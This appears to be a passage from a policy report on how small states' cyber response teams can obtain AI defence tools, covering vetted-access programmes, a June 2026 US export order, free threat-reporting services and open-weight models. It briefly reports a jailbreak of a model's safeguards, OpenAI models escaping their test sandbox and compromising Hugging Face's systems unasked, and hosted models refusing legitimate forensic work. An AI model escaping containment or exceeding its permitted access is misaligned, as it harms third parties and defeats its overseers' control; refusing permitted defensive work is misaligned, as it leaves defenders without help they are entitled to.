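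## Vetted access to frontier AI models

A donor can pay for an AI tool only if its maker will supply it, and the makers of the strongest tools choose who may use them. Under vetted access, a developer runs a restricted model on its own computers or a cloud company's, and only approved organisations may use it over the internet. Governments or their agencies decide who gets help in the earlier designs, but here a company decides, usually long before any attack. Since June 2026 the US government has taken a growing part in the decision. Users never hold the model, so they lose the tool when the company or the US government ends their access, though they keep the repairs they made with it.

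### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners would search their own code and open-source code for flaws and fix them.

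Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits to cover their use of the model during the trial. Afterwards they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million received. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, because open-source maintainers have to check and fix whatever the partners report.

Before the launch, Anthropic staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an outsider crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to give an ordinary user full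 control of the machine. The maintainers of all three projects had patched these flaws by the day of the announcement.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, on condition that each first met its security requirements. Many supplied power, water, health care or communications, and others made software that governments around the world rely on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company looked for organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

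This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, since one repair in a widely used program protects everybody who runs it. But the test measures how widely software is used, and a small country's own systems are used only there. An attack could shut down a tax office serving two million people for months, even though the office's software falls far below the threshold.

By June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each in eight weeks. Anthropic did not say how many the partners had fixed, and it described verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. A joint report by the security bodies Cloud Security Alliance, SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch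 them.

### What reaches a state without access

Published patches also fix the flaws that restricted models find, so a ministry in Malawi that runs Linux benefits from Glasswing without applying, paying or knowing that the programme exists. This is probably the largest benefit of vetted access for states outside the frontier, and a US government order cannot remove patches already installed.

ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for the EU's own institutions, used several frontier models to review 27 software projects. According to Zorz, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed that 95 percent were real. Reports this accurate are worth reading even for a maintainer with little time. ENISA also found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and fixes for all four are publicly available.

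The benefit is limited to shared software, since a search for flaws in software with 100 million users will not cover a system that one ministry commissioned for itself. The benefit is also small in countries where administrators install patches months late.

### How large the lead was

How much exclusion matters depends on how much better the restricted model is than those anybody can buy. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, yet its launch had not caused similar alarm.

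According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises AI research, Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in developing exploits, which means turning known flaws into working attacks. It was about seven months ahead of the trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Glasswing coincided with a sharp rise in publicly recorded flaws, but its partners had also begun to spend far more on searching, and a weaker model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

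If that is right, a CSIRT without access to Mythos Preview lost less than it might have feared, because it mostly needs to find and close flaws, and public models were already good at that. The restricted model was furthest ahead at building working attacks, the skill an attacker wants most, which is a point in favour of restricting it. The CSIRT still lost something, because a working attack is the best proof that a flaw is serious, and a small team with 500 possible flaws needs to know which ten to fix first. The review covers only the models of that spring, and later ones are much stronger.

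### Which governments got in

The *Financial Times* reported that NATO and ENISA were among the bodies that received Mythos Preview in the June expansion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic did not name any of the 150 organizations. Britain's AISI had the model for testing from the start, and American agencies had discussed it with Anthropic before the launch. Anthropic's April and June announcements do not mention the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes members, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, though some of them may have access that has not been made public.

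OpenAI has disclosed more about its users. By November, those it had approved included ENISA, NATO and the French, German, Polish and Ukrainian agencies. OpenAI announced the offer to Ukraine in September, on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. Ukraine's CERT handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025, about 16 a day, so it will have many opportunities to use the tool.

All of these governments and bodies belong to the Western alliance or have its active support. No African, Latin American or Pacific government appears among the named users of either programme. Some may be on the unpublished part of the lists, and Anthropic promised in June to extend its geographical reach. But even if the government of every new partner's country had also benefited, the new partners come from more than 15 countries, a small share of the UN's 193 members.

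### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a few Glasswing partners. Soon afterwards the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and had got the model to identify several software flaws.

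At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He forbade the company to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the United States, without a licence from his department. The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of the letter.

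Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, Americans included. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to every company would halt all new releases. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Glasswing partners could presumably keep using Mythos Preview.

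On 12 June the company said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. At the end of the month it acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. It added that every other model it had tested, including weaker ones and one from a Chinese developer, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. But the company wanted the order lifted, and the government did not publish its own evidence.

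Lawyers found the order strange. The Commerce Department often writes privately to American firms to require licences for sales to particular buyers, for example in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. It also noted speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick had treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department control remote access.

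An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The lawsuit would offer little reassurance to a foreign CSIRT, because the models became unavailable on the evening the letter arrived and a court would need weeks or months to decide whether the letter was lawful.

The government then relaxed the order in stages, starting with American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 26 June Lutnick exempted these "certain trusted partners" and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". On the same day, at the government's request, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. As far as anyone knows, that developer had received no such order.

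On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him confirming that nobody needed a licence for the models any longer. In return, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and deal with security risks, according to a letter that DW cites via Reuters. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks.

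Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, but access to Mythos 5 was less certain for foreign Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 30 June only the approved American organisations had regained Mythos 5, and that the company was still coordinating with the government over its other partners at home and abroad. A one-line update the next day recorded that access to both models had been restored, but did not mention those partners.

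On 22 June, during the shutdown, the Five Eyes agencies urged defenders to use AI, although the order barred citizens of four of the five countries from the two newest Claude models. France's digital ambassador warned at the UN in July against depending on AI that others control, but by November France had access to OpenAI's hosted models. The allies seem to have judged the tools too useful to refuse and to have spread their risk among suppliers.

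Having several suppliers would have protected against the June order because it named only one company, but it would help less against a general rule. If the US government can treat remote use of one American model as an export, it can do so for all of them, and NATO, ENISA and Poland would then lose their tools at the same time.

The interruption lasted just under three weeks, about as long as the tax office in the small country had between the ransomware attack and its filing deadline. Any plan to share AI defences through hosted models has to keep working through an interruption of that length, so the team needs to know in advance which weaker or open-weight model it will switch to, and to have tried that model on the same logs.

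### A gate with two keepers

After the controls ended, the US government kept a role in choosing who gets Anthropic's strongest tools. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company widened access to Mythos 5 through security firms and set aside $35 million in credits for open-source developers. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its various access arrangements with three levels, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. Glasswing's members moved to Specialized, the highest level. Anthropic and the US government jointly carry out an in-depth review of newcomers to that level.

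The published rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are the clearest guide to how a national CSIRT's application would be handled. The CSIRT would submit one application, in which it describes its work and vouches for its own security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, so a team that applies on the day of an attack will probably get an answer too late.

Anthropic also considers the country an applicant works in, including its legal environment, the risk that someone passes the capability on, and the risk that the state compels the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Some countries house their national CSIRT inside an intelligence service, and such a team could find it harder to get access than one inside a telecoms regulator. This gives governments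 that want access a reason to separate their CSIRT from the intelligence service.

Approval covers work on an organisation's own code and systems. Anyone who wants to use the model on somebody else's systems must apply again, for each service. Only one kind of service is now open for applications. In it, the approved firm's staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a list of findings or repaired code. A contractor in the EU Cybersecurity Reserve could use Mythos at the tax office once it had this second approval. The EU's travelling team and Australia's Pacific teams would probably need it too, though Anthropic wrote the rules with commercial firms in mind. Even a national CSIRT might need it, because it spends most of its time on other agencies' networks.

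Users also need some technical competence to meet the conditions. By 15 December 2026, those at the lowest level must adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the long-lived passwords that programs use to reach a model. The programme normally requires Anthropic to retain customers' data and lets its staff review suspicious use, so a ministry would have to accept that a foreign company may read some of what its analysts send. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep this data in cloud storage they control, but this was not yet available in October.

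Teams without vetted access can use the models on general sale to review code, suggest patches and sort alerts, but Anthropic warns that its safeguards may interrupt malware analysis, which is the task facing the analysts at the tax office. The safeguard that Anthropic built in June to satisfy the US government made this worse. It blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often, which hinders defenders who had no part in the dispute.

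### OpenAI's wider door

OpenAI began from the view that a company should not choose which defenders to favour. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot in February in which security staff who proved their identity would have fewer requests refused. In April the company extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the most thoroughly checked of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained to accept more security work. This version can examine a compiled program for malware or flaws without the source code, which is useful when the supplier of an old government system has gone out of business.

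OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) rejects the idea that it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers objective criteria, such as identity checks, which it hopes to automate. At the time, Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's tighter control. The difference has since narrowed, as OpenAI limits its most permissive models to approved organisations and Anthropic now takes applications from individuals for its lowest level of access.

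The programme became part of Daybreak, which has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's ordinary models for common security work, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for riskier tasks such as simulated attacks. In August OpenAI let security and consulting firms, including Accenture, Capgemini, CrowdStrike and Sophos, use these models in their work for customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the firm. Customers receive only the results, as at Anthropic.

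The largest offer came on 3 September, when OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support, and aimed to have defenders use it within six months. That is more than twenty times what the EU has set aside for three years of its Cybersecurity Reserve, although OpenAI values the access at prices it sets itself, so its actual cost may be far lower. OpenAI put the United States first, giving priority to water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments and small banks. A pilot with MS-ISAC, a body that shares warnings among American state and local agencies, adds hands-on help. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), partner countries would follow "in the coming weeks", but the company did not say which countries or how it would choose them.

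The American pilot is a better model for capacity building than the headline billion-dollar figure. MS-ISAC already has ties to thousands of small public bodies, and it can train their staff, help them decide which findings matter and coordinate repairs. AfricaCERT or a regional training centre could do the same elsewhere. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, its November account of work abroad, covers NATO and allied governments, which already have capable teams.

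On 21 October OpenAI published a policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI argues that defenders have a brief advantage, a "defender's window", and that governments should help them use it before hacking ability spreads. It also argues that governments should require all developers, companies that host models, and users to secure the systems they control, and should pay attention to old failings such as weak access controls and neglected maintenance.

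The blueprint also acknowledges that OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them during internal tests with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. This was probably the attack that Hugging Face's representative had described at the UN in July. Vetting customers does not prevent this kind of accident, which can begin inside the developer's laboratory.

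### Is the gate worth it?

Supporters of gating argue that it gives defenders a head start. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. OpenAI argued in an April plan that the best way to cut the risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than adversaries can adapt. If the makers of operating systems and browsers can search their code for flaws first, attackers will later find fewer to use. Even a short head start is useful, because the repairs remain in place after it ends.

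Critics reply that attackers are not waiting. Sasha Baker, who heads national security policy at OpenAI, said in April that malicious groups can do real harm with "capable mid-tier systems". Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, went further and read the Five Eyes warning as a sign that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep such capabilities from malicious actors. Both are probably right about the longer run. But AISI's hardest test showed that the strongest models still give attackers an extra advantage, and delaying that for six months has some value. How much depends on whether defenders use the time to install patches, and patching is where small states are weakest.

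The other objection concerns who decides which organisations get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A ministry with three cyber security staff can't lobby the way a large bank can. Published criteria and an application form are fairer, and both companies have moved towards them. But a foreign company still judges a government's laws, and at Anthropic's highest level of access another government helps to judge them. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body that brings together companies and governments might be ideal for running this work in the medium term. Excluded states could appeal to such a body.

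The June order did limited damage because it lasted less than three weeks and affected only two models, which had been out for three days. But a state planning its defences has to consider what Washington could do next time, perhaps during a trade dispute or to a country it had quarrelled with. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick showed that he could exempt named organisations together with their foreign staff, so an ally could partly protect itself by asking now for a standing exemption for its national CSIRT. Poland or Australia might get one. A state that Washington has no particular reason to favour probably would not, and would do better to assume that it could lose access to any hosted model at short notice.

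## Free threat reports, open-source tools and open-weight models

A government that could lose access to a hosted model overnight has a reason to look for defences that nobody can withdraw. A commons of defence is a stock of information, software and AI models that defenders in any country may use without asking another state for help, belonging to an alliance or getting anyone's approval. Published patches are its most familiar part. A national CSIRT can also use free reports about weak points in its country's networks, open-source software for exchanging signs of attack, and open-weight models.

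### Shadowserver's daily reports

The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit founded in 2004, searches the whole internet for vulnerable and infected machines and tells the people responsible for them. Shadowserver (2026) says it supports more than 10,000 organisations, including 201 national CSIRTs in 175 countries and territories.

Shadowserver's main method is scanning. Every device on the public internet has a numerical address, and each service it offers, such as a website or a remote login, answers on a numbered port. Every day, Shadowserver tries 148 ports on each of 3.7 billion addresses. The reply often shows which program is running and in which version, and so whether it has a known flaw. The foundation also runs about 2,700 honeypots, which are decoy machines that record whoever attacks them. Its sinkholes are servers that receive traffic infected computers would otherwise send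 to criminals, which lets the foundation identify each computer that connects.

Shadowserver sends a national CSIRT a daily list of the exposed, vulnerable or infected devices in its country, with a severity level for each. The small country's tax office was running an unpatched remote-access server that faced the internet, so a scan would probably have found it weeks before the ransomware attack. But the CSIRT would have received only an address and the name of a flaw. Its staff would have had to work out that the address belonged to the tax office, telephone the right person and persuade them to install the patch. Scans also miss systems behind a firewall, and they can't find an unknown flaw in a permit system that a local firm wrote for one ministry.

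The reports sometimes include evidence seized by police. In June 2026, according to Shadowserver's *News & Insights*, investigators obtained almost 30 million logins stolen by the StealC malware, and the foundation passed parts of the data to defenders so they could clean the affected computers. Since November, Shadowserver has also scanned for exposed AI attack tools.

It is hard to say how many of the reported machines are repaired. Shadowserver's public dashboard shows two years of figures for each country, so an evaluator can check whether a country's count of exposed devices has fallen, but a fall would not prove that the reports caused it.

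### Who pays for a free service

Shadowserver's *Alliance & Funding Drive* (2025) put its running costs at $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year. That is about $27,000 for each country it serves, and less than half of what the EU has set aside per year for its Cybersecurity Reserve. Fewer than 1 percent of the organisations that receive Shadowserver's reports give it any money.

This arrangement nearly collapsed in 2020. The networking company Cisco, the main funder for more than 15 years, decided to stop, as Krebs on Security (2020) reported. In its appeal for help, Shadowserver (2020) said that it had lost seven technical staff on loan from Cisco and had to move 104 racks of equipment to another building by 26 May. It needed $2.1 million to keep its American operation going until the end of the year. Ten weeks later the security company Trend Micro pledged $600,000, according to IPS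 News' *Shadowserver, an Internet Guardian, Finds a Lifeline*, and the service survived.

Since October 2022 the Shadowserver Foundation has relied mainly on an alliance of paying partners. Partners can influence which threats Shadowserver works on next, so a CSIRT that pays nothing gets the data but has less say over priorities. Governments contribute too, and Shadowserver (2025) named the UK Foreign Office first when thanking its supporters. In its 2025 appeal, Shadowserver still described steady funding as a major challenge.

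Donors have begun to share responsibility for such services. The Common Good Cyber Fund pools money from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and private donors. On 2 December 2026 it granted $3.85 million over two years to 14 non-profits (Afonso, 2026, *Announcing the 2026 Common Good Cyber Fund Grantees*). That total would cover Shadowserver's running costs for less than ten months.

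A poor country is unlikely to lose free threat reports because of a dispute with Washington, though it might lose a hosted model that way. It could lose the reports if a sponsor changed its plans.

### MISP and the exchange of clues

Shadowserver's scans show a country where it is exposed. To learn what attackers are doing elsewhere, the country's CSIRT needs other teams to share what they have seen. Many teams do this with MISP (originally short for Malware Information Sharing Platform), which is free software. CIRCL, a national CSIRT in Luxembourg, leads its development.

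After the attack on the tax office, an analyst would enter the attackers' addresses, the fingerprints of their files and the flaw they used into MISP as one structured record, and choose who may see it. The software then copies the record to partner teams' systems. A CSIRT in a neighbouring country can search its own logs for the same addresses that afternoon, without anyone having to email or retype them.

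Anyone may download MISP, but sharing information through it depends on trust, so a team has to ask to join a sharing community. CIRCL runs several. The largest, mainly for private companies and researchers, has over 1,500 organisations, according to MISP's training material, and a smaller, closer-knit one serves national CSIRTs. The most sensitive information is open only to members whom the others accept. Being accepted is much easier than passing a frontier developer's review, but a government with a reputation for hacking its neighbours might still be refused.

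Shared threat data also arrives faster than people can read it. In 2017 ENISA listed the main weaknesses of threat intelligence platforms, including too much data, few ways to judge relevance and limited tools for analysis. A team of four that connects to every available feed may become less sure what to do.

### What a small team needs

Free services are of limited use without people to act on them, as West Africa shows. Shadowserver's *ECOWAS Region* (2026) examined the twelve member states of the Economic Community of West African States. The national CSIRTs of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Togo all subscribe to Shadowserver's daily reports. Two member states have no defined national CSIRT, so nobody there can take charge of a national report. Individual banks, hospitals and ministries can still sign up for reports on their own networks.

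A CSIRT that does subscribe needs software to sort the data, which is also free. IntelMQ collects and processes threat feeds, Elasticsearch stores and searches them, and Kibana turns them into charts. The team also needs an up-to-date list of who runs which network and an automatic way to warn those operators. The Dominican Republic's CSIRT already runs such a warning service, so a middle-income country can do this.

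The main shortage is of skilled people. Shadowserver has met national teams whose staff lack the technical skills to use the data it sends them, and it recognises that governments struggle to match private salaries. It suggests university internships and long secondments from companies, and it runs courses on handling its feeds. Donors' usual projects could help, because an analyst who learns to automate these reports can keep using them after the project ends, with no licence to renew.

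Open-source work may help a team keep its people. In *Beyond tools*, a CIRCL presentation, Dulaunoy (2026) describes the autonomy that open-source work gives staff as a strong incentive to stay. CIRCL is a well-established team in a rich country, though, and a CSIRT that cannot spare anyone for software development may not see the same effect.

### How Hugging Face investigated its own intrusion

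A language model can do some of the reading that a small team has no time for. An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why defenders may want to run one on their own machines. The company noticed the break-in by using AI to sort its security alerts. It then needed to work out what the intruder had done from more than 17,000 recorded events.

Its staff first tried frontier models over the internet. They had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

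The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen passwords and keys, and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that neither the attack data nor the passwords and keys in it left the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, and says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

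The company is describing its own success and has a commercial interest in open models. Its staff also had expertise that, as its representative admitted at the UN, few others have. The difficulty with safeguards is more general, as Anthropic's own warning about malware analysis suggests. A team that applies for vetted access on the day of an attack will probably get it too late. National teams have noticed, and ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* described the blocked investigation to Thai readers.

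The tax office would gain even more from having its logs analysed locally. A model on the CSIRT's own machine could do this overnight without any foreigner seeing taxpayers' records, so the government would not need to find an official who could lawfully grant foreigners access.

### How far behind, and how cheap

A team that relies on open-weight models accepts weaker tools than the best attackers may have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The NCSC assumed a similar lag of four to six months in its forecast after the Zero Energy result.

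These averages hide some variation. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in mid-July. CAISI (2026) reported that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models, including at turning flaws into working attacks. Weakness at building attacks matters less to a CSIRT than to an attacker, because a CSIRT spends most of its time reading logs and closing known holes.

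Lower prices help small teams. The news site The Decoder reports that the open models in AISI's comparison cost much less to run than the closed ones they matched. If, purely as an illustration, the price of a given ability fell tenfold in a year, the cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack run would fall from $168 to about $17.

That sum holds ability constant, but attackers will improve. A CSIRT would pay very little to stay at last year's ability but more to keep pace with attackers, and criminals can run the same cheap models.

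### Does wide access favour defenders?

On 1 July 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came back on sale, the security researcher Joshua Saxe made the case for wide access in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He starts from the premise that attackers can use a model to find flaws, and defenders can use the same ability to fix them before the software ships. The outcome then depends on who adopts the model faster and uses it better.

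His second premise is that defenders are better placed to do so because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack. This is true of Microsoft and Google, but much less true of a CSIRT with four analysts, which did not write the tax office's software and owns few powerful computers. A country with such a team benefits indirectly, by installing the patches that large companies produce.

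Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain, because a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses without AI. He points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years and have not transformed attackers' operations. But the criminals who attack tax offices are often not skilled or well funded, and AI could help them a great deal. Saxe also cited the NCSC, among others, for the view that AI had so far mostly improved existing tactics. By December the same agency thought the newest models could possibly compromise some British company networks. British officials had seen no matching rise in attacks by November, however, which supports his lack of alarm so far.

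The fourth premise is the most important. Attackers already have strong models, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, and anybody can remove an open-weight model's safety training and retrain it for attack. Closed models are less attractive to attackers because the developers' staff watch for abuse and block it. Restrictions on closed models therefore mainly hinder defenders, as they did at Hugging Face two weeks later.

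Saxe concludes from this that developers should offer their closed models widely, monitor their use and respond quickly to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. That recommendation depends on a further premise, that democracies running their servers with models under China's indirect control would be more dangerous than attackers gaining some extra ability. In any case, he doubts that the United States and China could agree to stop the spread.

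The main objection starts from his own fourth premise. Publishing a model's weights also gives the model to attackers, who can remove its safeguards and use it unmonitored. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks it set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Nobody can undo the release either, and The Decoder quotes AISI's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

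The objection only slightly weakens Saxe's case for wide, monitored access to closed models, since a company can correct a mistake there. It is a much stronger argument against releasing the most capable models openly, because software makers would lose the head start that even a few months' delay gives them. His reply about China gives democracies a reason to want their own open models, but it doesn't show that these have to be the most capable ones.

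The CSIRT's own decision is simpler. Attackers can already use GLM-5.2 because it is public, so refusing to use it would only weaken the defence. Saxe's worry about Chinese control still deserves attention. Running the model on a machine with no internet connection keeps data from leaking out, and letting it read copies of logs is far safer than letting it run commands on live servers. Neither precaution would reveal whether someone had trained the model to overlook certain intruders, and few small teams could test for that.

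### Staff, computing power and upkeep

A CSIRT in Malawi can download the open-weight model GLM-5.2 without applying to anybody, and an order like Washington's of June 2026 would not affect a copy already running there. The developer can still decide not to publish its next version. The saved copy would keep working, but it would fall further behind attackers every month.

The team also needs machines to run the model on. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure said that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers, rather than a very expensive server, would be enough to run GLM-5.2 for forensic work. This is weak evidence, but if the reader is right, the equipment would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which a modest donor project could cover. Renting computing power from a cloud company would be cheaper for occasional use, but the logs would leave the country and the company could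 end the service.

Neighbouring states could buy the machines together. West African governments are planning a regional centre for sharing information about threats, and Shadowserver notes that the centre's members could split its operating costs, which they cannot do with a national team. Such a centre might also host an open-weight model. Its members would have to agree on who may use the model first when several are under attack, and decide whether to trust one another with their logs.

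Staff are harder to share, because a person has to check the model's findings and then get the tax office to act on them. Someone also has to maintain the system. Dulaunoy compares maintaining old open-source software to archaeology, because outdated components pile up inside it and each may have flaws. CIRCL does this for more than 17 projects, with money from Luxembourg and the EU. A CSIRT that runs its own model similarly has to update the software around it, test each new version on its own logs and keep intruders out of a machine that holds copies of the government's most sensitive records.

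## Could these channels carry AI defences? The argument, premise by premise

Many governments lack the staff and equipment to run a model, so it makes sense to ask whether the schemes that already send experts and money across borders could also deliver AI defences. Some researchers suggest that if the leading states shared the benefits of frontier AI, other states might limit their own development of it in return. The argument for this exchange has five premises.

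1. A lack of tools holds back states outside the frontier.
2. Existing institutions reach those states.
3. A helper can lend a defensive AI tool without handing over a means of attack.
4. The help survives changes of government and policy.
5. The help is worth enough that a state would accept limits on its own frontier AI development in return.

The first four would justify sharing AI defences for their own sake. Only the exchange needs the fifth, which is the weakest.

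### A shortage of tools or of people

The best evidence that tools matter comes from the large American technology firms that got early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used data on all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities to compare them with Chinese and Russian technology firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. They evidently had enough staff to make use of a better tool. The difference may also reflect other changes, such as the extra money that Glasswing's partners spent on searching for flaws.

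Mosk found no sign that attackers took advantage of the additional disclosures. The number of flaws they exploited did not change, and the share they exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds. This is reassuring for any country that installs patches within a month, but many small states take longer. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, sent about half as many reports to the firms with access and more to other firms.

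A national CSIRT has far fewer people than these companies. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give defenders an advantage from new AI abilities, warns that many defenders lack the expertise and resources to use AI tools even when they are available. According to Digital Watch, all the speakers on the June 2025 panel on developing economies saw a shortage of skilled people as the main constraint, though they disagreed about much else.

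An invented example shows when tools limit a response team and when staffing does. Suppose a country that belongs to no alliance has a 12-person national CSIRT. A donor scans the government's software with an AI model and gives the team a list of 400 serious flaws. Each flaw takes 6 staff hours to check and fix, so the whole list takes 2,400 hours. The team can spare 240 hours a week, or 20 per person, because it also has incidents to handle. Clearing the list takes ten weeks, and the average flaw stays open for about five weeks. The table varies these assumptions.

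| Situation | Flaws on the list | Hours per flaw | Team hours per week | Weeks to clear the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team as described | 400 | 6 | 240 | 10 |
| A better scanner finds twice as many flaws | 800 | 6 | 240 | 20 |
| Two people leave | 400 | 6 | 200 | 12 |
| A donor pays for six more people | 400 | 6 | 360 | 6.7 |
| The model also drafts and tests the repairs | 400 | 2 | 240 | 3.3 |
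| Six more people and a model that drafts repairs | 400 | 2 | 360 | 2.2 |

The team does benefit from the first scan. If its staff needed 20 hours to find each flaw by hand, finding and fixing all 400 would take them 43 weeks. But once the list is longer than the team can handle, a scanner that finds more flaws only adds to the backlog.

The team can repair 40 flaws a week, working 240 hours at 6 hours per flaw. If searches find fewer than that, the team has time to spare and a better scanner would help. If they find more, the backlog grows until the team gets more people or repairs flaws faster. Even 30 new flaws a week would leave only 60 hours a week for the original list, which would then take 40 weeks.

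A tool can also do some of the staff's work. Cutting the repair time from 6 hours to 2 has the same effect as hiring 24 more people. Large companies are already using AI for repairs. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners were using the model to write patches. A model could also help by ranking the flaws. If it could show that an outsider could reach only 40 of the 400, the team could close the dangerous ones in the first week. Claude Mythos Preview's lead in building working attacks would help a small team do this.

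The example optimistically assumes that the CSIRT can fix what it finds. In practice, a ministry or its supplier usually owns the software and may not respond, and a model can't shorten that part of the work much. So the premise holds for a country whose own software nobody has ever searched, but not for one that already receives more warnings than its staff can act on, and many countries are in both positions.

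### Who would answer a country with no allies

The 12-person team now needs someone to scan its systems and someone to help with the repairs. It cannot use NATO's support capability, which serves allies. It can ask the EU's travelling team to visit, but that team has mostly gone to countries with which the EU wants closer ties. To use the Cybersecurity Reserve, the country needs an association agreement and a Council decision. American threat-hunting teams will come if they are interested in the country's intruders, and Australia's teams will come if the country is a Pacific island.

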